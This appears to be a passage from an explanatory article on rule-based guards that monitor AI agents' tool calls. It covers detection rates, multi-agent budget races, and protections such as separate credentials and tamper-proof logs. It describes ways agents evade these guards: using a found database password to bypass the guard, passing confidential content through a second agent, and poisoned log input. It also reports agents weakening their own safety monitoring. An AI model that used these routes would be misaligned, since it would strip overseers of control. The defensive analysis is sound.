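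Kekatos and colleagues found the same limit in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. Their general rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, mostly because the harm lay in what the text meant. A classifier could judge the text, but it would bring back the problems of learned definitions of harm.

A single call can also contain many actions. If an agent is allowed to run scripts, a script that deletes a thousand files appears in the guard's log as one call.

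Gaps in the rules also let ordinary violations through. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, their contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most important input to the checks raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to rules the contracts did not cover.

### Several agents at once

Agents can break a rule together even when each agent's action would be allowed on its own. Suppose a department has £1,000 left in its budget, and two agents with separate shields each propose a payment of £800. If both shields check the balance before either payment goes through, both approve, and the department spends £1,600. A single shield that handles one payment at a time would prevent this, but only if every agent that can spend the money has to go through that shield.

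Information can also pass between agents. A rule might forbid an agent that has read a confidential file from emailing anyone outside the company. That agent could summarise the file for a second agent, which is allowed to send the email because it has never opened the file. ContrAgent's rules can refer to one agent reading data that another wrote, so they could cover this case if the agents communicate through a logged channel. But its check for untrusted data only matches values, so it does not track information that a model has reworded. Xiao and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment and leave contracts for whole groups of agents to future work.

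### Keeping the guard out of the agent's reach

Like any shield, these guards work only if the agent cannot bypass or change them. If a customer-service agent can also run commands on a server, it might find a database password and issue a refund directly, without the guard checking it. An agent could do this without hostile aims, because a blocked call is an obstacle to finishing its task. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

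Ordinary security practice offers several protections:

- The guard runs as a separate program, under an account that the agent cannot use.
- Only the guard holds the credentials for the tools, so a call that bypasses it fails.
- The agent cannot edit the rules, the log or the guard's settings, and a person approves any change to them.
- If the guard stops responding, the tools stop working.

These protections are harder to maintain around agents that write and deploy a company's software, because the guard is software too. Its code and the systems that install it must also be off limits to the agent. A guard that only checks rules can be a fairly small program, so it would be a good candidate for machine-checked proof, which AI has made much easier to produce.

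The log also needs protection, because a monitor that reads a false history will enforce the rules incorrectly. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues do not cover how to defend that channel. The planted payee shows that an attacker may not need access to the log if the monitor accepts text from an email as fact.

None of these experiments tested a strong agent trying to defeat its guard. The adversaries were simulated customers, planted text and prepared chains of calls, and the agents used models well behind the best available in December 2026. A more demanding test would reward a leading model for completing forbidden tasks in an isolated copy of a company's systems. Investigators would then check the copied systems for forbidden effects, because the guard's log would not include a call that had bypassed it.
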